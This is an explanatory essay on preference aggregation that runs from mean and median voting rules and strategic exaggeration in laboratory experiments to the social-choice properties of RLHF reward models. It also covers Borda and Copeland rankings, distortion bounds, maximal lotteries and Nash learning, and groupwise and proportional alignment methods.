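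A guarantee against the worst case may not matter much if a group knows roughly what its members think. When Caragiannis and colleagues compared the two rules on bell curves cut off at the ends of the scale, evenly spaced phantoms did better for most combinations of mean and spread, but the median did better when opinions were tightly clustered. They also proved that the ordinary median has the lowest worst-case error of any rule of this kind when the population is symmetric around an unknown centre, the number of answers is odd and the scale has no limits.

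### More than one budget

If the club sets separate budgets for repairs and events and takes the median of each, the proof that nobody can manipulate the median still applies to each budget. A member who judges outcomes by their distance from her own figures can't bring either median closer by misreporting, so she can't bring the pair closer either. The same is true if the club adds phantoms to each budget.

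This requires people's preferences on one issue not to depend on the result of another. Suppose a member would ideally spend 50 on repairs and 50 on events, but mainly wants the total to be 100. If most of the others want 80 for events, she would rather have 20 for repairs than 50, and she may gain by answering 20 for repairs. Even where the separate medians are strategyproof, they can violate unanimity when there are three or more issues, as they did for the neighbours' lighting, trees and benches.

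When people divide a fixed sum, the medians of their answers also may not add up to that sum. *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) gives an example with three people and three projects. Each person wants to split the money equally between two projects, and each leaves out a different one. The median for every project is then half the money, so the medians add up to one and a half times the money available. The means always add up to the right total, because each person's answer does.

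The obvious repair is to scale the medians up or down until they fit, but then people can manipulate them. Puppe and Rollmann show how with five people and 100 units of money:

| Person | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 65 | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 82 |
| 4 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| Scaled to 100 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75 |

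If person 1 asks for (35, 35, 30) instead, the medians become 10, 10 and 30. These add up to 50, so the group doubles them and gets (20, 20, 60), which is what person 1 really wanted. She got this by asking for less for project 3 and more for the other two, but only her answer on project 3 changed a median.

### What people do in the laboratory

In *Mean voting rule and strategical behavior*, Marchese and Montefiori (2005) ran an early experiment on whether people exaggerate when a group takes the mean. Participants voted on how much of a public good to provide. The researchers also considered how much voters knew and compared the mean with the median. According to Renault and Trannoy, participants did not strongly misrepresent their preferences, and the results fell between those expected from honest and strategic voting.

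Participants in a later experiment exaggerated more. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, put 135 students at the University of Cyprus into groups of five. In each of up to 80 rounds, every student got a different ideal point between 1 and 100 and earned 100 points minus the distance between that ideal point and the group's result. Students could see each other's ideal points, and they had at least 20 seconds to watch the others' votes and change their own. The group's result was the mean of the votes for a third of the students, the median for another third, and a trimmed mean that left out the highest and lowest votes for the rest.

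Louis and colleagues show why, in theory, trimming doesn't cure exaggeration, though people often recommend it because an extreme answer that gets thrown out seems pointless. Suppose the club uses the trimmed mean and the members answer 0, 0, 0, 90 and 100. After dropping one 0 and the 100, it averages 0, 0 and 90 and gets 30, the same result as when members answer strategically under the ordinary mean. The member who wants 30 now has to answer 90 to get it, instead of 50 under the ordinary mean.

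The trimmed mean has phantoms of its own:

| Rule | Phantoms for five people | Club's result with honest answers | Club's result with strategic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 35 | 30 |
| Trimmed mean | 0, 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Median | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 25 | 25 |

(For the trimmed mean and the median, Louis and colleagues need a stricter kind of equilibrium, in which no group of people can all gain by changing their answers together. Otherwise any result is possible. If all five members answered 70, for example, nobody could change the result alone, even though four of them want much less.)

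Trimming moves the phantoms away from the centre. In general this means that the more answers a group trims, the closer the strategic result gets to the median ideal point, and the further it gets from the middle of the scale, unless it stays the same. The experiment found this pattern. These are average distances in points:

| Distance | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the result to the predicted strategic result | 4.63 | 6.30 | 2.30 |
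| From the result to what honest answers would give | 8.45 | 9.41 | 2.30 |
| From the result to the median ideal point | 16.95 | 13.26 | 2.30 |
| From the result to the middle of the scale | 15.63 | 20.28 | 31.05 |
| From a student's answer to her own ideal point | 20.28 | 19.53 | 12.54 |

Under both the mean and the trimmed mean, most answers were at one end of the scale. Trimming did not stop people from exaggerating, and the small difference in exaggeration between the two rules was not statistically significant. The students were not perfectly strategic, though. Louis and colleagues estimate that results under these rules were a mixture of the strategic prediction, weighted 77 percent, and the honest one, weighted 23 percent.

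Not everyone answered honestly under the median either. Students in the middle position answered within 2.78 points of their ideal points on average, but those at the extremes were 18.60 points off, about as far as under the mean. This fits the theory, because someone far from the median can't gain by lying, but she also loses nothing if her answer stays on the same side of the median. The club's median would still be 25 if the member who wants 90 answered 40. So a group that uses the median can trust the result more than the individual answers, and it should not publish those answers as a record of what its members want.

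Louis and colleagues chose ideal points for which the rules should give different results, and each participant knew what the others wanted. In most real groups, it is probably harder to judge how much to exaggerate.

The Karlsruhe experiment of Puppe and Rollmann tested a harder problem. In 2015, 120 participants in groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. Half of the groups used the mean and half used the scaled medians. Each group played with three different sets of ideal points. For each set, it played five rounds in which people knew only their own ideal point and three in which they knew everyone's. Each rule produced 288 results:

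| Results that | Mean | Scaled medians |
|---|---|---|
| Matched what honest answers would give | 0% | 13.5% |
| Matched the predicted equilibrium | 2.8% | 13.5% |
| Were efficient | 69.8% | 76.7% |
| Gave the highest possible total payoff | 0% | 13.2% |

Under the mean, people voted for extreme divisions when the best strategy was easy to find, but played the equilibrium less often when it was harder to find. Under the scaled medians, many people gave answers that served them well, but remarkably few of those answers were honest. Nobody in the position of person 1 exploited the scaling, so a rule that people can manipulate in theory may still be safe in practice if it's hard to work out how.

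The exact matches make the mean look worse than it is, because one person's mistake always moves a mean but often leaves a median unchanged. Puppe and Rollmann also found that the scaled medians produced significantly higher total payoffs on average. This probably depends in part on how they paid people. A participant earned 200 units if the group chose her ideal division, about 105 if the group was 4 units away from it, and about 42 if it was 20 units away. Because payoffs fell so steeply, the best result for the group was always one person's ideal division, and a compromise fairly close to everybody's ideal was worth little. If losses had grown with the square of distance, the mean might have done better.

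### Does exaggeration matter in a large group?

One person's influence on the mean shrinks as the group grows. In the club of five, answering 100 instead of 90 raises the mean by 2 points. In a club of 1,000, it raises the mean by only 0.01, and nobody can move the mean by more than 0.1. If people won't lie for so small a gain, the mean is strategyproof in practice.

Lars Ehlers, Hans Peters and Ton Storcken made this idea precise in 2004 by requiring only that nobody can gain more than a little by misreporting. Renault and Trannoy summarise the result as follows. Suppose there are at least five people and more than one issue, and small changes in the outcome make only small differences to anyone. Then the mean is the only rule that meets this weaker requirement in large groups, treats everyone alike and respects unanimous answers. This is a good reason to use the mean in a large anonymous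 survey, where people gain little by exaggerating and cannot easily find out how others answered.

That reason is weaker where people can organise. Suppose the club of 1,000 contains 200 copies of each of the five original members. If the 600 people who want 10, 20 or 25 all follow a newsletter's advice to answer 0, and the others answer honestly, the mean drops from 35 to 24. The advice is easy to follow, because each person only needs to know which side of the likely result she is on. If the other side organises too, the equilibrium is 30, as it was for five people. A larger group gives each person less reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't reduce the effect if everyone does it. Under the median, the result would drop to 0 if all 600 answered 0, which would leave some of them worse off, including the 200 who want 25 and would have got it by answering honestly.

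## Which aggregate does a language model learn from people's pairwise choices?

Developers of language models also combine many people's preferences, and their usual method does this without anyone choosing a voting rule. In this method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives each response a single score, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. When annotators disagree, the scores determine which response ranks higher.

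Most developers link scores to choices with the *Bradley–Terry model*. If r(y) is the score of response y, the chance that a person prefers y to another response z is

σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 point raises an option's chance to about 73 percent. The model treats disagreement as noise around one true set of scores. But *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) points out that annotators may also disagree because their values differ. A developer can still fit the scores in that case, but they amount to the result of a vote because there is no shared truth to estimate.

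### Why the scores follow the Borda ranking

Suppose the developer knows P(y, z), the share of people who prefer y to z, for every pair of candidate responses. Suppose also that every pair counts equally and that each response can have any score. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model then means choosing the scores that minimize the loss

L = −Σ P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different candidates. Halpern and colleagues prove that the best scores rank the responses by Borda score, their average share of wins.

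When the score r(y) of a response y increases slightly, the loss from comparing y with another response z changes at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z), which is the predicted share of people who prefer y minus the actual share. At the minimum of the total loss, these differences must add up to zero over all of y's rivals, since otherwise a small change in r(y) would reduce the loss. So the average share that the model predicts for y equals its actual average share, which is its Borda score.

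The rest of the proof shows that responses with higher Borda scores have higher r. We count a comparison of y with itself as half a win. This adds ½ to both the predicted and the actual total, because σ(0) = ½, and doesn't change the order of the Borda scores. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all the candidates z. The Borda score of y is then f(r(y)). Since f is the same for every response and rises with t, one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher r.

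The proof assumes that some set of scores minimizes the loss. No set does if everyone prefers one response to all the others, because raising that response's score always reduces the loss further. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, avoid this problem by adding a small penalty on the squares of the scores, and show that the scores still rank the responses by Borda count.

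Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual averages to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, though all of them assumed the Bradley–Terry model was true. Anderson and colleagues published a version close to the one above in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF, crediting Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results from 2014.

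Siththaranjan and colleagues also widened its scope to cover *hidden context*, their term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples are the annotator's identity and the criterion she applies. In one of Anthropic's public datasets, annotators judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model fitted to both parts combines the two criteria by Borda count, even if every annotator agrees about each of them.

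### A majority that loses

Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has the same example with five people and their favourite colours. With A's score set at 0, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

| Comparison | Share who prefer the first | Share that the fitted scores predict |
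|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

B comes first, although 60 percent of people prefer A to B. The predicted share is wrong for every pair, but each option's average share is correct, at 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C.

Without C, A would come first. Adding C helps B more than A because everyone prefers B to C, but not everyone prefers A to C. This is Borda's failure of independence, which also occurs in elections. Elections have an official list of candidates, whereas in RLHF the candidates are usually whatever responses a language model generated. If the model generates some responses more often than others, each rival counts in proportion to how often it appears, and B comes first only if C makes up more than a fifth of the candidates.

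A reasonable argument for B is that nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 percent of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and they mention the standard criticism that such a rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones. In this example, though, B counts as widely acceptable because it beats C, which may be a response no developer would ever want to use.

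The final stage of training can turn B's small lead into a large one. In the ideal case, training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The developer chooses β, and a larger value moves the model further from its original behaviour. If the original model gives A, B and C equally often, B's probability rises to 51 percent when β is 1. When β is 5, B's probability rises to 82 percent and A's falls to 18 percent.

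Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators who understand this have a reason to misreport their preferences. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, A would come first.

### Keeping only the majority's label

Many developers ask several annotators about each comparison and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these labels produces the Copeland rule. This follows from the proof above because every share is now 1 or 0, so a response's average share of wins is the fraction of its pairwise contests that it wins. A wins both of its contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

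This works only if the label matches the majority of the whole population, and a few annotators may not be enough for that. Suppose the developer labels many comparisons like these, each by a majority vote of three people chosen at random. A majority of the three favours A over B 64.8 percent of the time, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. A's average share is then 0.648 and B's is 0.676, so B still comes first. With five people per comparison, the averages are 0.683 and 0.659, so A comes first. The number of annotators the developer pays for can therefore change which response the language model learns to give.

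In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) try to get the Copeland result by changing the loss instead of the labels. Their loss levels off once one response's score is well above the other's, so large margins count for little more than small ones. They prove that this loss gives the higher score to the majority's choice in any single comparison. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss does this too when A and B are the only responses, so the proof doesn't settle what happens with three. Their loss also penalizes large differences between scores. In the example, a small penalty puts A first, as they intend, but a very large one makes the scores proportional to the Borda margins and puts B first again.

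### Four ways of saying the same thing

A language model often gives the same answer in several wordings. Suppose the candidates are four versions of A and one each of B and C, and annotators are evenly split between the versions of A. Each version of A has an average share of 0.54, and B has 0.52, so A comes first. A would also come first, by 0.60 to 0.58, if there were four versions of B and one each of A and C. Nobody's preferences have changed, but in both cases C is a smaller part of the candidate set, so B's easy win over C counts for less.

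Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes that adding a near-copy of a response should hardly change the existing scores, and that the copy should get almost the same score as the original. The paper shows that standard reward learning doesn't meet these requirements.

Their repair gives each candidate a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two candidates' weights. Four versions of A share roughly the weight that one version had, so adding them makes little difference. The guarantee holds only if people's preferences change gradually as one response turns into another. In an experiment with neural networks, near-copies affected the standard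 method significantly more than the weighted one.

It is hard to decide which responses are close. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes its wording but reverses its meaning, so a measure based on wording would treat two opposite answers as copies. Halpern and colleagues add that the result also depends on the space of possible responses the developer starts from. In the example, B still comes first if C's weight is more than a fifth, and A comes first if it is less. With the weights, the order of A and B no longer depends on paraphrases, but it does depend on the developer's choice of space.

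### When the reward model overrules everyone

Borda never reverses a unanimous preference, and neither does the Bradley–Terry model when each response can have its own score. But a practical reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates every score from features of the response. Ge and colleagues studied *linear* rewards, in which the score is a sum of fixed features multiplied by fitted weights. They proved that such a reward can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator.

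An example with four responses and two features shows how this happens. Seventy percent of annotators judge a response by the sum of its detail and warmth, so they rank the responses W, X, Y, Z from best to worst. The other 30 percent want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth, so they rank them Y, Z, X, W. Everyone prefers Y to Z.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Fitted score |
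|---|---|---|---|
| W | 11 | 13 | 1.163 |
| X | 6 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 0.095 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 0.140 |

The best-fitting weights are about 0.083 for each unit of detail and 0.019 for each unit of warmth, and they put Z above Y. The same two weights have to fit all six comparisons. Seventy percent of people prefer X to both Y and Z, even though X has no warmth, and a larger weight on warmth would fit those two comparisons worse. Y and Z are so alike that getting their order right would improve the fit only slightly. If each response could have its own score, Y would score well above Z, because their average shares are 0.53 and 0.20.

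The example also violates a second condition, *pairwise majority consistency*. If majorities produce a consistent ranking that the reward model can also produce, the fitted scores must give that ranking. Here the majorities rank the responses W, X, Y, Z, and equal weights on detail and warmth would produce the same ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that Ge and colleagues' own construction violates both conditions too.

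Ge and colleagues' theorem covers a broad class of convex losses, whose penalties for ranking a pair wrongly grow at a steady or increasing rate. Majority labels don't solve the problem either, because they don't distinguish a unanimous preference from one of 51 percent. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only this information must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. They propose a different rule, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it places responses with many majority wins as high as possible, starting from the top. This rule meets both conditions, but it doesn't minimize a smooth loss, so developers can't simply substitute it for the usual one.

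Two papers study repairs closer to ordinary training. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear rewards that violates the two conditions less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model does. The algorithm also handles incomplete comparisons and Condorcet cycles. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, consider better data instead. They prove that a linear reward respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two responses always differ by the same amount. Majority consistency can still fail with such data, and unanimity can fail too if the differences vary in size. Rescaling the differences to the same length is easy, but covering all directions evenly may require collecting more comparisons.

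Hollender and Kraiczy also show that more flexible reward models can contradict a preference that everyone shares. This can happen with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with neural networks that have one hidden layer and limits on their size and weights. They suspect that it can also happen with the large networks developers use.

These results all prove that the failure happens for some set of responses and annotators, but they don't show how often it happens. For polynomials, Hollender and Kraiczy's construction needs more responses as the degree goes up, from 4 for a linear reward to 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. A flexible enough model could fit those same responses correctly. Large groups of annotators are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response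 that is worse on every principle could then get the higher score.

### Does Arrow's theorem apply?

Mishra argues in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) that Arrow's theorem limits RLHF just as it limits voting, since any way of combining feedback that meets Arrow's other conditions is a dictatorship. This is correct for the idealized method at the start of this section. That method accepts any set of rankings and its scores always produce a ranking, so it must break another of Arrow's conditions.

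Like the Borda count in elections, it breaks the independence condition. An and colleagues compare several training objectives, including ones that imitate other voting rules, and all of them fail independence.

Arrow's theorem still applies when a reward model works only from the shares of people who prefer each response, because the theorem covers every function of people's rankings, including those that first reduce the rankings to shares. There is a stronger case for an exception if people's choices are partly random. Someone who slightly prefers A might choose it 55 percent of the time, and someone who strongly prefers it 95 percent of the time, so the shares would contain information about strength of preference that Arrow excluded. But using that information assumes that everyone is equally consistent. A careless annotator with strong preferences can look just like a careful one with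 mild preferences, which is the problem of comparing utility between people.

The reward model's scores don't help either, since anyone can turn scores into a ranking. Ge and colleagues do this when they test whether rewards meet their conditions.

On balance, restricting the reward model to certain functions makes the aggregation problem worse. It can cause failures of unanimity that Borda doesn't have. It could help, because it may also restrict what annotators can want, but with linear rewards this works only when there is one feature. Everyone then wants either more of that feature or less, so majority rule cannot produce a cycle. Black avoided Arrow's result in a similar way, by assuming single-peaked preferences. With two features, a linear reward can rank three responses in any order if they don't lie on a straight line when plotted by their features, so Arrow's theorem applies to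 those three.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a reward model's features turn Arrow's impossibility into a trade-off. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match each share, the first response in each pair would need to score ln 2 (about 0.69) points higher than the second. But the three differences always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once, so no scores can match all three shares. Features too crude to distinguish A from C would hide part of the cycle, but the model would then treat two different responses as the same.

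Dong and colleagues split the reward model's excess loss into a part caused by missing distinctions and a part caused by cycles, and they argue that richer features reduce the first and increase the second. In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. But richer features can't raise the lowest possible loss if the model can ignore them. In the example with three responses, the best scores are equal with either set of features, so the total loss stays the same and only its division between the two parts changes. The higher losses with many features in the experiments therefore probably come from limits on the fitted models rather than from Arrow's theorem.

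The best reason to doubt that Arrow's theorem is relevant here is that nobody needs a full ranking of the responses. Asking only for a winner doesn't avoid the problem, because a similar theorem covers that case, as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes. But while an election has to name a winner, a language model gives many responses, each with some probability, so it doesn't have to treat any one of them as the group's choice. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) warns that differences between social choice and RLHF affect how established results carry over, and this is one such difference.

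Standard RLHF makes little use of this freedom, because it first fits a reward model that ranks the responses. For the cycle of two-thirds majorities, the fitted scores are all equal, so training leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the original model gave A 80 percent of the time, the trained model would too, even though two-thirds of people prefer C to A.

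## What would other aggregates recover from the same feedback?

Standard RLHF turns pairwise choices into something close to a Borda ranking, but a developer could apply a different rule to the same choices. If the aim is to do people the most good in total, the natural target is the response with the highest mean utility. The developer can't identify that response from pairwise choices, even with only two responses and an unlimited number of comparisons.

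Suppose each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model based on her own utilities. Here are two populations:

| People | How much more A is worth to them than B | How often they pick A |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1: everyone | 0.08 | 52% |
| Population 2: 80 percent of people | 0.58 | 64% |
| Population 2: the other 20 percent | −3.18 | 4% |

A wins 52 percent of the comparisons in both populations, but its mean utility is 0.08 higher than B's in the first and 0.17 lower in the second.

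The win rate hides this difference because the minority in the second population already picks A only 4 percent of the time, and could hardly pick it less often if they disliked it twice as much. If each unit of utility instead changed the chance of picking A by 10 percentage points, the win rate would be 50 percent plus 10 points for each unit of A's mean lead, and the developer could calculate that lead from the win rate. Halpern and colleagues point out that only a linear link between utility and choice allows this. If people always pick the response they like better, their choices contain no information about how much better they like it.

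If the same person answered many times, the share of times she picked A would show how much she prefers it, though comparing her with other people would still require everyone to be equally consistent. The problem arises when we pool a few answers from each of many people.

### How much can a rule lose?

A rule that can't identify the best response may still come close to it. Its *distortion* is the worst-case ratio between the highest possible mean utility and the mean utility the rule achieves. A rule with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the highest possible mean utility.

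In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate this ratio for several training methods. They assume that each person's utility for every response lies between 0 and 1, and that she picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). The number β, which is the same for everyone, measures how sharply choices follow utility. They consider one prompt at a time, with a fixed list of responses and an unlimited sample of people.

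If each person makes only one comparison and there are many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about β/2 when β is large. To see why, let β be 4. Suppose 17 percent of people have a utility of 1 for response A and 0 for all the others, and 83 percent have 0 for A and 0.1 for each of the others. The minority almost always picks A, and the majority picks it 40 percent of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. All the other contests are ties too, so a rule can find A only by luck. Yet A's mean utility is 0.17 and every other response's is 0.083. If we make the majority's 0.1 smaller and shrink the minority to keep the ties, the ratio rises from about 2.05 towards 2.07, the value of the formula.

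Gölz and colleagues also prove that Borda's distortion is at most the square of this figure:

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit on Borda's distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, Borda's distortion is at least about β, which is twice the best possible, but its exact growth rate is unknown. The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably because they reveal less about the strength of their preferences. If someone always picks her favourite of two responses, her choices don't show how strongly she prefers it, whereas wavering would show that the two are close.

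The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to its users' choices. In the worst case, a language model lower in such a ranking could be several times as useful on average as the one at the top.

### A game between two sets of answers

A *maximal lottery* achieves the best possible guarantee. It is a set of probabilities over the responses that no other set beats on average. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

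Suppose 40 percent of people rank three responses A, B, C, 35 percent rank them B, C, A, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B. The majorities form a Condorcet cycle:

| Contest | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 65 to 35 | 30 |
| B against C | 75 to 25 | 50 |
| C against A | 60 to 40 | 20 |

Suppose two players each choose a response, and the one whose response more people prefer wins the margin from the other. A player who always chooses A loses 20 points a round to an opponent who always chooses C. If she instead chooses A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, her average gain is 20c − 30b against an opponent who chooses A, 30a − 50c against B, and 50b − 20a against C. All three are zero when a is 0.5, b is 0.2 and c is 0.3. No opponent can then beat her on average, so these probabilities are the maximal lottery.

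*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a language model to play this game. Training compares the model's answers with those of an opponent, often an earlier version of the same model, and adjusts the model so that people are more likely to prefer its answers. The developer doesn't reduce the comparisons to one score per response. A penalty usually keeps both players close to the original model.

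If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it all the probability. In the earlier example, where 60 percent of people rank A, B, C and 40 percent rank B, C, A, it always returns A, whether or not C is a candidate. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the lottery either, although Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can.

The proof of the utility guarantee is short. Let β be 4 again. If a person's utility for x is higher than for y by some gap, her chance of picking x is at most 0.5 plus the gap, and at least 0.5 plus 0.482 times the gap. It follows that, whichever she prefers, her chance of picking x is at most

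0.5 + u(x) − 0.482 u(y).

Let x be a response drawn from the maximal lottery and y the response with the highest mean utility. People pick x over y at least half the time, so the average of u(x) − 0.482 u(y) can't be negative. The lottery's mean utility is therefore at least 0.482 times the highest possible, so the highest possible is at most about 2.07 times the lottery's.

Along with this guarantee, the lottery has some strange properties. In the cycle, B has the highest Borda score, but the lottery chooses it least often. Moving B up in people's rankings can even lower its probability. Suppose 5 of the 40 percent who rank A, B, C had ranked A, C, B instead. B's margin over C would be 40, and the lottery would give B a probability of 22 percent. If those people then moved B above C, B's probability would drop to 20 percent. This happens because each response's probability depends on the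 margin between the other two.

Each user also receives one answer, not a set of probabilities. Whichever answer someone gets, a majority would have preferred another. For example, three in ten users would get C, though 75 percent of people prefer B to C. Two people who ask the same question may also get different or even contradictory answers. This is probably harmless if the answers differ only in tone, but not if they disagree about whether to see a doctor.

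How much the cycles matter depends on how often they occur, which Halpern and colleagues don't report. Judgments of model responses could resemble the ranked elections described earlier, which almost always had a Condorcet winner, or the internet polls, which often didn't. But even if cycles are rare, the choice between Borda and a maximal lottery matters, because the two methods can differ when there is no cycle.

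### When the model has to stay close to the original

The bounds on Borda assume that training can move the model any distance from its original behaviour. Developers normally keep it close to that behaviour, and Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

In a version of their example with β at 8, almost everyone has a utility of 0.125 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The other 0.2 percent of people have a utility of 1 for B and 0 for A and C. The original model almost never produces C, and the limit on training prevents it from learning to. The choice is therefore between A, with a mean utility of 0.125, and B, with 0.002.

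Suppose, though, that C appears in the comparison data about 3,000 times as often as A or B. The scores of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often they beat C. B beats C in 0.23 percent of comparisons and A in 0.19 percent, because the tiny minority nearly always picks B over C. B therefore gets the higher score, and RLHF favours a response with about a sixtieth of A's mean utility. Nash learning would always achieve at least a quarter of the best mean utility possible among models equally close to the original.

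The example requires an extreme mismatch between the responses people compare and those the model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, analyse that mismatch and a form of RLHF with "reward clipping", which limits how extreme the scores can be. They conclude that RLHF is a "decent utilitarian aligner", so the exponential result is best read as a warning about a particular kind of training data.

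### Different answers for different groups

A maximal lottery for the whole population can serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured this with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison from each person in the training data, trained several methods on the results, and used other people's ratings to calculate the utility each method achieved. They compared every group's mean utility with the best that a single lottery could have given it.

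Nash learning's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did better under random choice than under a policy learned from the whole population's preferences. The paper's own method gave 1.08. It learns a separate lottery for each group and mixes the lotteries for people who belong to several groups, such as older coffee experts who work from home.

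The method can do better than any single lottery because it can treat users differently. If half the users have utilities of 1 for A and 0 for B, and the other half have the reverse, every lottery has a mean utility of 0.5. A model that knows which half a user belongs to can achieve 1. Brodkey and colleagues prove that their method asymptotically matches the best general distortion bound in every group at once. They also prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 if its members share a favourite response that the model can give.

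In a second study, an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played sixteen personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The worst-group figures were 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the new method. Random choice did much worse this time, at 1.74, partly because two of the six answers were false.

Those figures assume that people always pick the response they rate higher, in which case the theory guarantees nothing. With β at 4, Nash learning's figures were 1.27 for coffee and 1.32 for the answers, so even the worst-served groups lost much less than the worst case of 2.07 for a whole population. But both studies are exploratory. Brodkey and colleagues chose some groups because their preferences differed from the average, and the main comparisons don't include standard RLHF.

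### Answers in proportion to their supporters

If 51 percent of people prefer one of two responses, a model trained with RLHF or Nash learning will choose it every time unless a penalty prevents this. If two people in a hundred then switch to the other response, the model switches completely. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model instead give each response roughly as often as people rank it first.

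The purest version of this idea is *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and gives her favourite response. Despite the name, everyone has the same chance of being the dictator. Nobody can gain by lying, since her answer matters only when she is picked, and then she gets what she asked for. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as its main example of a strategyproof rule. (The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't forbid this, because it covers only rules that don't use chance.)

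However, pairwise choices don't always reveal what people rank first. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and half ranks them C, B, A, every pairwise comparison is a tie. The same is true if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Random dictatorship would never choose B in the first population but would choose it half the time in the second, even though the comparisons are identical.

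Kim and colleagues therefore work out which sets of first-choice shares are compatible with the comparisons and build a policy close to them. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so its first-choice share can't exceed its lowest win rate. In the cycle from the game above, the lowest win rates are 40 percent for A, 35 for B and 25 for C. The first-choice shares must add up to 100 percent, and so do these limits, so each share must equal its limit. A fully proportional model would give A, B and C with these probabilities, whereas the maximal lottery gives them with probabilities of 50, 20 and 30 percent.

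The method has two new guarantees. Each response's probability is at least some fraction of its first-choice share, and there is a limit on what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up a share w of the population can't push its favourite's probability above γ₁w + γ₂, where the two constants add up to 1. With both at 0.5, for example, a group of 30 percent could reach at most 65 percent, and with γ₁ at 1 it could reach at most 30 percent. Kim and colleagues prove that RLHF and Nash learning, without a penalty for leaving the original model, provide neither guarantee, whatever constants are chosen.

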